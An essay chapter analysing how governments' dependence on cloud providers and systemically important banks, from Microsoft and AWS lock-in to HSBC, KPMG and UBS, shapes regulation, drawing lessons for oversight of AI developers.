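Cloud companies have long charged "egress fees" for taking data out of their data centres. At five cents a gigabyte, for example, moving a million gigabytes costs $50,000. An agency that leaves for good pays this once, but one that stores its data with one company and analyses it with another pays repeatedly. The fee therefore also discourages customers from using two suppliers at the same time.

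Software is usually harder to move than data. A team can rent a plain virtual computer, which every cloud company sells, or use one company's own database and messaging tools. Those tools save work, but a program written for them won't run elsewhere until someone has rewritten and tested parts of it. The British government's guidance, *Managing technical lock-in in the cloud*, advises teams to accept some lock-in because it lets them build simpler services and deliver them faster. That is sensible advice for a single team, but if hundreds of teams follow it, the government ends up with hundreds of systems that are expensive to move.

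Engineers also learn one company's tools, and much of that knowledge doesn't transfer to another's. A government has to approve a new supplier's security before trusting it with sensitive data, as the Pentagon found when it replaced Claude.

Microsoft's software licences can also make its cloud expensive to leave. Many of its cloud customers run Microsoft programs such as Windows Server and the database SQL Server, and in most cases they can't take licences they already own to Amazon's or Google's cloud. Amazon and Google can buy the software from Microsoft and pass on the cost, but Microsoft sometimes charges them more than it charges its own cloud customers. A department that uses Microsoft software may therefore pay more at Amazon even if Amazon's computers are just as cheap.

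### What Britain's competition regulator found

The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), Britain's competition regulator, finished an inquiry into the cloud market in July 2025. Customers in Britain spent £10.5 billion on cloud services in 2024, and spending had grown by nearly 30 percent a year since 2020. The CMA's *Cloud services market investigation* (2025) found that Microsoft and Amazon Web Services each had 30 to 40 percent of the market for basic computing and storage across Britain and the European Economic Area, while Google had 5 to 10 percent.

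The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) found that fewer than 1 percent of customers changed cloud provider in a year. This figure alone doesn't prove lock-in, because satisfied customers also stay. But the CMA also found that Microsoft and AWS had for years earned returns well above their cost of capital, which new competitors would normally reduce. It calculated that if prices were 5 percent too high, customers would be overpaying by about £500 million a year.

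The CMA's inquiry group recommended that its board consider giving Microsoft and Amazon "strategic market status", a legal designation that would let the regulator impose rules on how they run their cloud businesses. In March 2026 the board decided not to open an investigation into that designation for now. It preferred to negotiate, and the companies offered changes, which the CMA's *Actions on cloud and business software* (2026) lists.

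| Barrier to leaving | What the companies had changed by autumn 2026 |
|---|---|
| Egress fees | Free for customers who are switching, for at least 180 days. Lower for customers who use several clouds |
| Incompatible tools | Direct links between rival data centres, starting with Google's. A way for competitors to request better connections |
| Staff skills | AI tools that automate some of the work of moving |
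| Microsoft's licences | The CMA had seen no material progress by March |

The board still believed that customers needed more help to manage programs across several clouds. It opened an investigation into Microsoft's business software, including Windows, Office and its AI assistant Copilot. The investigation could also cover the licences. On 16 October the CMA proposed to give Microsoft strategic market status in business software, where about 20 million people in Britain use its products each month. The CMA must decide by 13 February 2027. The proposal would treat cloud services as an "adjacent activity", a market that Microsoft could distort through its power in software, according to Macfarlanes' *Windows Of Opportunity* (2026).

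According to The Indian Express' *UK competition regulator targets Microsoft's business software grip*, Microsoft welcomed what it called the CMA's acknowledgement that Microsoft's position in cloud computing didn't justify a designation. The CMA had said only that it would keep a formal cloud investigation under review and publish another update in spring 2027.

British officials' reliance on the two clouds may have encouraged this gentle approach, but growth policy explains it at least as well. Ministers wanted regulators to do more for growth, and in January 2025 they replaced the CMA's chairman with Doug Gurr, a former head of Amazon's British business. Gurr took no part in the March decision, but the board had to consider a government "strategic steer" to act proportionately and support growth. The board was also willing to confront Microsoft over software that nearly every British office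 uses, including those in the public sector.

The voluntary offers cost the companies less than they might appear to, because many of them extend to Britain what the EU's Data Act already requires in Europe, such as charging no more than cost for moving data between clouds. British customers therefore benefited from a binding rule made by the EU rather than by their own government. From January 2027 the Data Act also bans charges for switching altogether.

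### Britain's weaker hand as a buyer

In 2024 the technology news site The Register obtained a UK Cabinet Office paper on how government departments buy cloud services. In it, the consultant Chris Nesbitt-Smith wrote that lock-in was already limiting the government's negotiating power, and warned that within a decade the public sector could face "the end of its ability to negotiate ...". Data Center Dynamics' *Vendor lock-in causes negotiation issues for UK govt* reports his estimate that 45 percent of government cloud spending went to AWS, 45 percent to Microsoft and 5 percent to Google. Setting up a new cloud service often took six to nine months and cost more than £500,000, so a department that wanted to switch could expect a long delay before moving anything.

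Departments also accepted some of this lock-in in exchange for lower prices. An unnamed expert said that AWS offered bigger discounts to customers who paid in advance and promised to spend a minimum amount each year, commitments that a later government would find hard to end. AWS won 76 percent more in government contracts in 2022–23 than in the year before, according to IT Brew's *Cloud lock-in could entrench AWS and Azure across UK government, report warns* (2024).

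The government replied that it had agreements with 5,000 cloud suppliers, 91 percent of them small or medium-sized. The number of suppliers is weak evidence of its bargaining position if two companies receive nine-tenths of the money. AWS argued more persuasively that departments using its services were saving up to 60 percent. A customer can be locked in and still pay less than it would to run its own data centres.

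Nesbitt-Smith's paper offers only suggestive evidence. He forecast a loss of power and proposed a central marketplace for cloud services as the solution, but he didn't show that either company had raised prices because departments couldn't leave. Ofcom, the communications regulator that studied the market before the CMA, warned in its *Cloud services market study final report* that locked-in customers might pay more or miss out on new products.

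Some of Britain's weakness in bargaining with cloud suppliers comes from how the government buys rather than from dependence on them. The public sector spends at least £14 billion a year on digital technology, but the agency that negotiates its shared contracts had only 120 digital purchasing specialists, according to the National Audit Office's *Government's approach to technology suppliers* (2025). The auditors also found that discount agreements with companies such as Microsoft and AWS didn't make full use of the public sector's combined buying power, as Computer Weekly's *NAO flags shortcomings in government preferential pricing deals with big tech suppliers* reports. A department that negotiates alone has less to offer than the whole state would, even when switching is easy, so Britain could bargain better without moving any systems.

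### How hackers read American officials' email

In May and June 2023, hackers linked to the Chinese government broke into Microsoft-hosted email accounts at 22 organisations. The accounts belonged to more than 500 people, including the US commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, and the American ambassador to China. The hackers took about 60,000 messages from the State Department alone. The homeland security secretary asked the Cyber Safety Review Board, a panel of officials and private experts that studied major cyberattacks, to investigate.

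When someone signs in to an online mailbox, Microsoft's identity system issues a digital pass, called a token, and signs it with a secret key. The mail server checks the signature before opening the mailbox. The hackers had somehow obtained a key from 2016 and were signing their own tokens. Microsoft had planned to retire the key in March 2021 but had put it off. The key was meant only for consumer accounts, but a flaw in Microsoft's system made it work for government and company mail too. Because of these two mistakes, the hackers could use one stolen key to open essentially any account on the service worldwide.

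The State Department, a Microsoft customer, discovered the theft through an alert it had written to search a log of who had opened which messages. Microsoft supplied that log only with its premium licence, and the Commerce Department had a cheaper one. When Commerce staff tried to work out what the hackers had read, Microsoft couldn't help because it hadn't kept the earlier records. Commerce then turned on the premium logging, so the failure led a victim to use more of Microsoft's products. British victims also lacked the log, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre struggled to verify what Microsoft told it about earlier activity. Dependence on a supplier can therefore limit a government's ability to judge that supplier independently, as officials couldn't check Microsoft's account of its own failure without logs they hadn't paid for.

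The Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) nevertheless concluded that the intrusion "should never have occurred" and that Microsoft's security culture was inadequate. Other cloud companies had protections that Microsoft lacked. In September 2023 Microsoft published a probable explanation of how the hackers got the key. By November it had admitted to the Board that this explanation was inaccurate, but it corrected the public version only in March 2024, after the Board had repeatedly asked about it. At the end of the review Microsoft still didn't know how the hackers had obtained the key.

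Some of the Board's members were officials of a government that ran on Microsoft's products, yet they published these findings. The Board didn't buy the software or manage the contracts, so it could say things that a purchasing department might have withheld. But it relied on Microsoft's cooperation, which it described as full, and had no power to regulate or punish anyone, as CRN's *Microsoft Slammed By U.S. Board Over Cloud Email Breach* notes.

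### What the government did to Microsoft

The US government didn't suspend Microsoft from federal contracts or fine it over the theft. When the Air Force suspended Boeing, it could turn to Lockheed, but no competitor was ready to take over the email, documents and sign-in systems of most federal agencies. Regulators also had little to enforce in 2023, since no general federal law set security standards for cloud companies. The Board recommended that FedRAMP, the programme that approves cloud services for federal use, be allowed to conduct special reviews after serious incidents. That would have given the government a penalty short of dropping the supplier.

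In September 2025 the General Services Administration announced a government-wide agreement with Microsoft that included a year of free Copilot for agencies that already had the premium licence. The GSA expected to save about $3 billion in the first year, so the government still got something in return for its business. But the free assistant, like the one-dollar offers from AI developers, may also make it harder for departments to switch suppliers.

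More Microsoft security failures came to light in July 2025. The news organisation ProPublica reported that the company had used engineers in China to help maintain Defense Department cloud systems. Americans known as "digital escorts" typed in the engineers' commands, but often lacked the expertise to judge them. Hackers also used flaws in SharePoint, Microsoft's document-sharing software, to break into many organisations, including the agency that looks after America's nuclear weapons. The flaws affected copies that customers ran on their own machines, not the cloud version.

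Microsoft stopped using engineers in China for the Pentagon's systems within days of the report. Hegseth sent the company a formal letter of concern and ordered an outside audit. About six months later he designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, partly because it might one day tamper with Claude. He treated Microsoft more leniently, even though it had already given people in a rival state a part in running military systems. One would expect this from a dependent government, since the Pentagon could replace Claude but couldn't quickly replace Microsoft. But Microsoft changed its practice once it became public, while Anthropic refused to change its terms, and a government may reasonably go easier on a supplier that gives way.

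### Whether pressure on Microsoft worked

Microsoft did change a good deal without a fine. In July 2023, about a week after it disclosed the theft, it agreed with the US cybersecurity agency to give customers important logs previously reserved for the premium licence. Federal agencies had them by February 2024. In November 2023 it began its Secure Future Initiative, a company-wide security programme. A month after the Board's review, it announced that part of its senior executives' pay would depend on progress in security. In June 2024 its president, Brad Smith, told a House committee that Microsoft accepted responsibility for every failing the Board had listed. Robert Joyce, who served on the Board, credited the company with a "significant effort" to improve its basic security (Joyce 2024, in *Cyber Safety Review Board*).

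This was arguably successful regulation by a dependent state. The Board asked the whole industry for free logs, among other things, and by providing them Microsoft gave up a reason for customers to buy its most expensive licence. A fine would probably have achieved less, since Microsoft could easily have paid it. Embarrassment in front of more than a billion customers threatened much more revenue than any single government contract.

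This kind of pressure depends on someone telling the public what went wrong. Microsoft had published a mistaken explanation, and corrected it only because of a panel with access to its engineers. Outsiders also cannot easily tell how much safer Microsoft's products have become, because the company itself reports most of the programme's progress.

On 20 January 2025, the new Trump administration dismissed the Board's members along with everyone else on the Department of Homeland Security's advisory committees. Nextgov's *DHS cyber review board cleaned out in Trump move* (2025) quotes a memo that described this as part of a commitment to "eliminating the misuse of resources". The Board was then investigating Chinese hackers who had broken into American telephone companies. A former member expected that any new members would have to start almost from scratch, according to Axios' *Board firings,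 loyalty tests thin out U.S. government's cyber bench* (2025). There is little reason to think the administration was protecting Microsoft, since it emptied all the committees at once, including one on safe navigation in the Great Lakes, but the dismissals left no members on the one federal body that had publicly judged a supplier of this size.

### The European Commission as Microsoft's customer

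The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) enforces data-protection rules within the EU's own institutions. In March 2024, after an investigation of nearly three years, it found that the European Commission, which proposes Europe's privacy laws, had broken these rules by using Microsoft 365, the package that includes Word, Outlook and Teams. The Commission's contract with Microsoft didn't specify clearly enough which personal data Microsoft could collect and for what purposes, and the Commission hadn't ensured that data sent outside Europe would be properly protected.

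The EDPS ordered the Commission to correct the contract and, by 9 December 2024, to stop the flows of data to Microsoft and its subcontractors in countries without adequate protection. It didn't order the Commission to stop using Microsoft 365. It gave the Commission nine months to comply, saying it had taken account of the need not to compromise the Commission's ability to do its work. Even an independent watchdog had to allow for the Commission's dependence on Microsoft, but it did so through the deadline and still required compliance.

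As the theory of infrastructural power predicts, the Commission went to court against its own watchdog, the EDPS. Microsoft brought a separate case. Meanwhile, the Commission negotiated with Microsoft. It specified which data Microsoft could process and for which purposes, restricted where the data could go, and tightened the conditions under which Microsoft could disclose it to foreign authorities. In July 2025 the EDPS concluded that the Commission now complied and closed its case. It also encouraged other EU institutions to adopt the same protections.

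The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) had the authority to order changes, and it didn't have to weigh Europe-wide contracts or retrain thousands of officials if Microsoft's services were lost. The European Parliament and the member states' governments jointly appoint the supervisor for a fixed term, and the Commission can't give him instructions. His office had also begun testing open-source alternatives to Microsoft's tools in 2023.

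The order probably also made the Commission a stronger negotiator. The Commission could no longer accept the old terms to keep the service, so Microsoft had to choose between offering better terms and having trouble with one of its most prominent customers. In the bargaining model, this made the cost of leaving less relevant. A government could create this advantage deliberately by having one office buy AI models and giving another the power to forbid bad contracts.

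However, privacy terms are an easier test than AI safety. Microsoft could comply with the order by changing paperwork and where it sent data, and the product worked much as before. That wouldn't be true of an order to delay a model or make it refuse more requests.

### Europe's gatekeeper inquiry

As a regulator, the Commission opened inquiries on 18 November 2025 into whether Microsoft's Azure and Amazon's AWS should count as "gatekeepers" under the Digital Markets Act, which imposes extra duties on platforms that businesses can hardly avoid. Among other things, gatekeepers must let users move their data and must not favour their own services.

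Neither cloud met the Act's numerical thresholds, so the Commission could designate them only by showing that they were still important gateways. In preliminary findings on 25 June 2026, it argued that they were. It cited lock-in and high switching costs, and called the companies' AI tools and partnerships a "decisive factor" when customers chose a cloud, according to The Brussels Times' *EU warns Amazon, Microsoft cloud dominance could hamper competition*. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, linked the case to Europe's "tech sovereignty" (Pala, 2026, *EU moves to bring Amazon, Microsoft cloud services under tougher competition rules*).

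A year earlier, the British regulator had thought that AI was not yet changing competition between clouds very much. Both views may have been right when they were formed, because customers adopted AI quickly in between. If the Commission is right, governments that choose a cloud for its AI models will find it harder to change either the cloud or the models later.

The Commission had not announced a final decision by the start of December 2026. According to CNA's *Amazon, Microsoft cloud units to fall under new onerous Big Tech gatekeeper*, two people with direct knowledge told Reuters that it would designate both services as gatekeepers within weeks and add new obligations for them. The companies would then have six months to comply. AWS argues that European competition is healthy and that the new duties would overlap with existing rules. Microsoft complains that the Commission is ignoring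 Google's growth.

The EU is about to impose binding rules on two suppliers that its institutions and members rely on, partly because they are hard to leave. Britain relies on the same two companies but has accepted promises instead. As with rules for AI developers, the amount of dependence doesn't explain the difference.

### When dependence brings supervision

Financial regulators have gone furthest in treating dependence as grounds for oversight. They used to supervise only banks and insurers, and told them to manage their own suppliers. This stopped being enough once many banks moved to the same few cloud providers, because one failure could disrupt them all at once and no single bank could do much about it.

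The EU has responded with the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025 and lets European financial supervisors designate technology companies as critical and oversee them directly. The supervisors consider how much harm a company's failure would cause, how many important institutions use it for essential work, and how hard it would be to replace. They published the first list of 19 companies, including AWS, Google Cloud, Microsoft, Oracle, IBM and SAP, on 18 November 2025, the same day the Commission opened its gatekeeper inquiries.

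The supervisors can demand information, inspect a company's premises and recommend changes. If a company withholds information or refuses an inspection, the supervisors can charge it up to 1 percent of its average daily worldwide turnover for each day of delay, for up to six months. A company that takes in €365 billion a year could be charged up to €10 million a day. The supervisors can't impose this penalty on a company for ignoring a recommendation, but they can say publicly that it did. As a last resort, national regulators can make banks stop using the service.

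That last resort is less credible because it would hurt the banks as well as the supplier. DORA is meant to make it more credible by requiring banks to have exit plans for the services their essential work depends on, which lowers the cost of switching before anyone needs to switch. The supervisors have used their power to designate suppliers, but no penalty against one is publicly known.

Britain passed a similar law in 2023, and the detailed rules took effect in January 2025. The Treasury decides which suppliers are "critical third parties", meaning that their failure could threaten the stability of the financial system or confidence in it. The Bank of England and the financial regulators can use the law's powers only on suppliers the Treasury has named. They can set standards for these suppliers, order tests and investigations, criticise them publicly, and restrict or ban their services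 to banks.

In October 2025 a failure at AWS disrupted several British banks and the tax authority's website. The House of Commons Treasury Committee asked why the Treasury hadn't yet designated Amazon as an important supplier, which would let regulators use strong powers over it. In January 2026, a year after the rules for these suppliers took effect, the committee reported that the Treasury had still designated no companies, and urged it to designate the most important AI and cloud companies. The Treasury may have been slow because it had to gather evidence on each company first. But if officials were reluctant to designate a company, they could also delay like this without ever having to refuse.

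These laws are the best evidence in any of the cases that dependence can lead to more regulation. Under the European criteria, a company that customers can't replace is more likely to face inspectors. But the laws protect banks' customers from outages and cyberattacks, and they don't cover the government's own reliance on the same suppliers.

No company whose main business is developing AI models is on the European list. When a bank uses Claude through Amazon's cloud, the supervisors therefore oversee Amazon but not Anthropic, although the bank must still manage the risk from both. Google is a partial exception, since its cloud company is on the list and also sells the Gemini models. The supervisors revise the list every year and could add OpenAI or Anthropic if enough banks came to rely on them. But they would have to consider how easily banks could use another model instead, and the easier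 that is, the weaker the case for adding the developers.

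## Banks that governments could not afford to lose

Governments relied on large banks long before they relied on cloud companies or AI developers. Taxes, pensions and public salaries pass through bank accounts, and businesses borrow from banks to pay suppliers and staff. Banks also buy government debt and resell it to other investors. In the United States, about two dozen dealers, most of them owned by large banks, must bid whenever the Treasury auctions bonds. If one of the biggest banks closed suddenly, its customers couldn't pay their bills, and people with money in other banks might rush to withdraw it.

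A bank is "too big to fail" when the government would rather rescue it than accept the damage its collapse would cause. The phrase became common in 1984, after American regulators rescued Continental Illinois, then one of the country's ten largest banks. Such a bank benefits without threatening anyone, because lenders who expect a rescue charge it less interest, which lets it borrow more and take bigger risks. Fear of a collapse also gives regulators an unusually strong reason to go easy on the largest banks, but they have far more power over banks than anyone has over AI developers.

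### HSBC and the cost of a conviction

In December 2012 HSBC, Britain's largest bank, admitted breaking American laws on money laundering and sanctions. Drug traffickers, including Mexican and Colombian cartels, had laundered at least $881 million through its American subsidiary. The subsidiary had put Mexico in its lowest risk category and failed to monitor more than $670 billion in transfers from HSBC's Mexican business. HSBC paid $1.92 billion, about five weeks' income by one analyst's estimate, and the Justice Department prosecuted neither the bank nor any of its staff.

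The settlement was a deferred prosecution agreement, in which prosecutors file criminal charges but suspend them for a fixed period, here five years. The company admits the facts, pays a penalty and promises reforms. If it breaks its promises, prosecutors can take it to trial and use its admissions as evidence. If it keeps them, prosecutors drop the charges and the company avoids a conviction. This mattered to HSBC because a conviction or guilty plea would have obliged the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which licenses national banks, to consider revoking the bank's American charter.

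In *Too Big to Jail* (2016), the Republican staff of the House Financial Services Committee used internal Treasury emails to reconstruct how the government reached this decision. By early September 2012 the Justice Department's money-laundering section had recommended seeking a guilty plea, which surprised the British regulators who were on the agencies' weekly calls. On 10 September George Osborne, Britain's finance minister, wrote to the chairman of the Federal Reserve that prosecuting such an important bank could spread financial panic, particularly in Europe and Asia. The next day the British regulators called HSBC the second most systemically important bank in the world and warned that even a threat to its charter could cause a global disaster, though they did not argue outright against a prosecution. Eight weeks later Attorney General Eric Holder met HSBC's executives and offered them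 the deferred prosecution agreement.

He called it a take-it-or-leave-it offer with a one-week deadline. Negotiations lasted nearly five weeks, and HSBC won changes. Under the first draft, executives whose units failed on compliance would lose their whole bonus for the year. The final version covered only senior executives and made the loss possible rather than automatic.

The emails show what Treasury officials heard, but the Justice Department never gave the committee its own records, so the reasoning of the department's leaders is partly inferred. Republican staff also had an obvious interest in embarrassing a Democratic administration. The full committee never adopted their report, though Gulf News' *Some banks are too big even for US Justice Department* points out that no committee member dissented. The Treasury's reply to the Justice Department doesn't depend on the staff's interpretation.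 When asked how a prosecution would affect the financial system, the Treasury said it couldn't offer a meaningful assessment. The most detailed warnings came from the regulators and the finance minister of the bank's home country.

Holder himself provided the best-known evidence for this argument. In March 2013 he told senators that some banks had become so large that it was "difficult for us to prosecute them" when a charge might harm the national or even the world economy. American Banker noted that he was speaking generally, although the question had been about HSBC. In May he told the House that his words had been misconstrued and that "banks are not too big to jail". PBS presented this retreat alongside his earlier testimony.

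Prosecutors' next cases support the later statement better than the earlier one. In 2014 Credit Suisse pleaded guilty to helping Americans evade tax, and the French bank BNP Paribas pleaded guilty to breaking sanctions and paid almost $9 billion. Regulators had arranged beforehand that neither would lose its licence. New York's regulator also barred BNP from clearing certain dollar payments for a year, which hurt the bank without closing it. So prosecutors could still pursue large banks that governments depended on, but that dependence made them look for a penalty that left the service running. In HSBC's case they hadn't found one in time.

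### KPMG after Arthur Andersen

The collapse of the accounting firm Arthur Andersen had already given prosecutors a reason to be careful. In March 2002 the Justice Department indicted Andersen, one of the five largest accounting firms, for destroying documents about its client Enron, the bankrupt energy company. Clients left at once. A conviction that June ended Andersen's right to audit companies listed on American stock exchanges, and the firm, which had employed about 85,000 people around the world, all but vanished. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005, too late to save the firm.

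Only four large audit firms remained when prosecutors caught KPMG selling fraudulent tax shelters, which had cost the government at least $2.5 billion in unpaid tax. Listed companies must have an outside auditor, and few smaller firms could audit a multinational. Auditors also can't do certain other work for the same client, so a company that used one big firm as its auditor and two others as consultants might have had only one alternative auditor. If only three big firms had remained, some companies would have had none. In August 2005 KPMG signed a deferred prosecution agreement, paid $456 million and accepted an outside monitor.

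The government let its need for auditors limit the punishment for a fraud against its own tax authority. It did charge individuals, which *Too big to fail, too big to jail*, a paper on the HSBC case, recommends because the risk to the financial system lies in institutions and not in people. A country can manage without a few KPMG partners. But the approach has its own difficulties. A judge dismissed the charges against thirteen of the KPMG defendants because prosecutors had pressed the firm to stop paying their lawyers, and the firm, under threat of indictment, had agreed.

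There are about as many leading AI developers as there were large auditors in 2002. Andersen's collapse gives an AI regulator reason to avoid any penalty that takes effect all at once and can't be undone. The Pentagon's designation of Anthropic was fairly close to such a penalty, but Anthropic survived because, unlike Andersen, it could keep selling to nearly all its customers.

### When every bank is weak

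HSBC and KPMG are single cases, and others may have ended differently. In *Too Many to Fail?*, Brown and Dinç (2011) looked for the same caution in a larger sample, studying bank failures in 21 emerging-market countries during the 1990s. They asked whether a government treats a failing bank differently when the rest of the banking system is also in trouble.

They used a hazard model, a method that medical researchers use to study survival. The hazard is the chance that something happens to a bank in the next short period, given that it hasn't happened yet. In its usual form the model is

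h(t) = h₀(t) × exp(βx)

where h₀(t) is the ordinary hazard at time t, x is a feature of the bank or its country, and β is the effect of that feature. If x were the weakness of the other banks and β were −0.7, one more unit of weakness would roughly halve the chance that the government steps in, because exp(−0.7) is about 0.5. Failing banks can also leave the sample in other ways, for instance when a competitor buys them, and a bank that a competitor has bought can no longer be closed by the state. The version Brown and Dinç used, called a competing-risk model, estimates each kind of exit separately.

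Brown and Dinç found that governments were less likely to take over or close a failing bank when the banking system was weak, even after accounting for the state of the economy, financial crises, the size of the bank and the danger of panic spreading. The effect was stronger for larger banks. This is forbearance, a regulator's choice not to enforce a rule it could enforce. It was caused more by the condition of the industry than by the importance of any one firm.

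Forbearance can be reasonable, since closing ten bad banks in a month might do more harm than keeping them open, but it has drawbacks. *Does Going Easy on Distressed Banks Help the Macroeconomy?* compares American states during the savings-and-loan crisis of the 1980s, when regulators left many insolvent lenders open. States with more forbearance had more lending and property activity at first, but larger falls in property, credit and output after the leniency ended in 1989. The paper estimates that stricter policy could have avoided the recession of 1990–91.

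The finding is relevant to a problem AI regulators already have. When the Commerce Department acted against Fable 5 in June, Anthropic replied that eight other models could write the same code. If so, the department could have treated all developers alike only by stopping most of the industry or nobody. Having several suppliers protects a government from one firm's failure, but not from a fault they all share.

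### Who could refuse a rescue

In the 2008 crisis, the American and British governments both wanted to put public money into all their large banks, including the sound ones. If only weak banks take the money, taking it marks a bank as weak, and taxpayers own shares in only the worst banks. On 13 October Henry Paulson, the Treasury secretary, called the heads of nine large American banks to Washington and told them to sell shares to the government. Some objected that they didn't need the money, but all nine signed. In Britain, HSBC declined and strengthened its British bank with its own funds. Barclays raised money from private investors, and the state ended up owning much of Royal Bank of Scotland and Lloyds.

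Culpepper and Reinke (2014), in *Structural Power and Bank Bailouts in the United Kingdom and the United States*, attribute the difference to where the banks earned their money. Large American banks expected most of their future income to come from the American market, so they couldn't defy its regulators. HSBC earned most of its revenue outside Britain, so it could say no to British regulators. On this account, the American bailouts showed how exposed the banks were to government pressure, although they are often cited as proof that banks controlled Washington. Culpepper noted in a summary for the London School of Economics that American taxpayers also got a share of the profits when the strong banks recovered. Britain sold its last shares in Royal Bank of Scotland in 2025, having recovered about £10 billion less in total than it had put in.

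This refines Lindblom's idea that business is powerful because the economy needs it. A bank gained power over the government when it depended on the country less than the country depended on it. Britain needed Royal Bank of Scotland at least as much as it needed HSBC, yet Royal Bank of Scotland had no choice.

Woll (2016) also compared national rescues, but argues that finance is strongest when banks fail to organise any collective response, because the government then has to carry the burden alone. Organisation and foreign revenue may both have mattered, and comparing a few countries can't easily separate their effects. For AI, though, Culpepper and Reinke's account fits Anthropic's behaviour in 2026, when it defied the Pentagon but obeyed the Commerce Department. Washington is in roughly the same position with American AI developers as it was with American banks in 2008, while London still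 faces firms that earn most of their money outside Britain.

### Stricter rules because a bank matters

After 2008, governments treated their dependence on large banks as a reason to regulate them more tightly. The Basel Committee, where central banks and supervisors set international standards, introduced an extra requirement for the world's most important banks to hold capital, the owners' money that absorbs losses before depositors or taxpayers have to. This surcharge ranges from 1 to 3.5 percent of a bank's assets, weighted for risk, so a bank with $1 trillion of weighted assets and a 2 percent surcharge needs another $20 billion of capital.

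Supervisors set the rate by scoring each bank in five equal categories: size, links with other institutions, activity across borders, complexity, and how hard it would be to find a substitute for its services. A bank that customers can't replace therefore faces a higher rate, though the committee capped the score for that category, which limits its effect. The European Union now uses a similar measure to choose which technology suppliers to oversee, based on how hard banks would find it to do without them.

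American law also made large banks write plans for their own orderly failure. Such measures reduced but didn't end the belief that the government would rescue the biggest banks, according to the American Action Forum, a centre-right think tank.

A government's own needs can still weaken these rules. In November 2025 American regulators loosened a limit on how much the largest banks may borrow relative to their capital, partly because it discouraged them from trading government bonds. The Treasury needs an active market in its debt. The banks' infrastructural power worked against this safety rule much as it had against the European tax on repos.

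### Switzerland and UBS

Credit Suisse, one of Switzerland's two global banks, was subject to a capital surcharge and had a plan for its own failure when depositors fled in March 2023. The government judged that carrying out the plan might set off an international crisis, so it used emergency powers to arrange a takeover by UBS, the other global bank. Switzerland now has one global bank, with a balance sheet larger than the country's annual output, according to cash.ch's *Insider*. The Swiss state solved one problem by making itself dependent on a single firm, as the Pentagon had done when it backed a launch monopoly.

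The government then proposed much stricter rules for UBS. The main one concerns how much of its own capital UBS must use to fund its foreign subsidiaries. Suppose a parent bank owns a foreign bank worth 50, which it paid for with 30 of its own capital and 20 of borrowed money. If the foreign bank becomes worthless, the capital covers only 30 of the loss, leaving a hole of 20 in the parent's accounts. Selling the subsidiary in a crisis may also open that hole. If the parent must use capital for the whole 50, there is no hole, and if it must use capital for 90 percent, the hole is 5.

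| Date | Proposal | Extra capital for UBS |
|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | Government plan: capital for the full value of foreign subsidiaries | About $24 billion |
| April 2026 | Bill keeps the full requirement, with easier rules elsewhere | More than $20 billion, by an earlier estimate |
| September 2026 | Upper house of parliament: 90 percent | About $16 billion |
| November 2026 | Lower-house committee: 90 percent | About $16 billion |

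UBS fought Switzerland's planned capital requirements for more than two years. In autumn 2025 it was studying a move abroad while people on both sides talked privately of a compromise, GDN Online reported. A group of lawmakers had told the bank they would "solve the problem by agreeing on a compromise", according to FStech's *Swiss parliament to water down capital requirements for UBS, sources say*. The government then conceded less than such talk suggested. It eased the rules on how banks count software and deferred tax, a change it estimated was worth about $3 billion, according to Bloomberg's *UBS Shares Rise on Report Swiss May Ease Part of Capital Package* (2025). It kept the full requirement for foreign subsidiaries, which Burroughes (2026) described as the point Bern would not give up. Officials were betting that UBS would accept most of their demands, according to Bloomberg's *Swiss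 Government Bets on UBS Climb-Down in Capital Deadlock*.

The upper house cut the requirement from 100 to 90 percent in September, still far from what UBS wanted. Bank leaders then revived talks about combining with a foreign bank, according to Hoffman (2026) in *UBS considers an exit from Switzerland*. Artisan Partners, one of the ten largest shareholders, urged the board to leave Switzerland. On 24 November the lower house's economic committee backed the same 90 percent by 13 votes to 12, according to Colliander (2026) in *Bakslag för UBS*. The full house is due to vote on 16 December, and UBS has promised to set out its options in early February, according to *UBS Aktie*, an article on a German stock-market site. If the house changes the text, the bill will return to the upper house and the process will run into 2027. The Social Democrats have hinted at a referendum if parliament softens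 the rules, according to Reuters' *Swiss parliamentary committee backs 90% capital plan for UBS*.

UBS's threat to leave has proved weak so far, probably because leaving would be expensive. Swissinfo's *‘Switzerland has spoken’. Will UBS leave?* reports that Morgan Stanley analysts think Switzerland could charge the bank an exit tax of up to $10 billion. If UBS stayed, it wouldn't spend the extra $16 billion, but would use that much more of its owners' money in place of debt, which costs more each year. If owners' money cost five percentage points more than debt, the rule would cost UBS $800 million a year, and the savings from leaving would take more than twelve years to cover the full exit tax. The bank could avoid the tax by letting a smaller foreign bank take it over on paper, but then it might have to share control. Another country might also impose strict rules of its own on such a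 large bank.

UBS could move its headquarters without closing its Swiss branches, so Switzerland would mainly lose tax, jobs and supervision of the whole group, rather than payments and loans. That makes the threat less frightening than a threat to cut off those services. Some Swiss commentators still think the losses could be large. Bilanz's *Diese Folgen hat der UBS-Entscheid für die Schweiz* (2026) credited parliament with defying the bank's lobbying but warned that lawmakers were putting the country's competitiveness at risk.

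A second set of proposals, from August 2026, would let the financial regulator, FINMA, fine banks and step in earlier. UBS accepts some of them, such as preparing collateral for emergency loans, but wants clearer limits on when FINMA can intervene and a right to challenge it in court, according to Observer's *UBS CEO Sergio Ermotti Wants Limits on Swiss Regulators’ Power to Intervene* (2026). Credit Suisse collapsed partly because it had too little collateral ready.

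Switzerland is the strongest counterexample to the idea that a state can't impose safety rules on a firm it can't replace. It has no other bank like UBS, yet its parliament is close to passing a costly capital rule over the bank's objections. It helped that voters had watched a bank fail and the state deal with the consequences. It also helped that the rule doesn't interrupt anything the state needs, since a bank with more capital goes on taking deposits and making loans, though perhaps at higher prices. An order to hold back an AI model, by contrast, takes away the thing the government uses. A rule requiring a developer to carry more insurance or spend more on security would be closer to the Swiss one, and a dependent government should find it easier to pass.

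### Licences, examiners and plans for failure

Bank supervisors have three powers that nobody has over AI developers. A bank needs a licence to open and can lose it. At the largest American banks, government examiners work on site all year, reading internal documents and questioning staff. The biggest banks must also keep plans that show how the authorities could break them up or sell them while customers keep using their accounts.

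Bank examiners give the government its own view of a firm, so it relies less on what the firm chooses to disclose. Amodei has made a similar proposal to place outside evaluators within AI companies, and his own company has offered to accept them. But examiners can't ensure that the government acts on what they find. When Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023, it had 31 unresolved warnings from supervisors.

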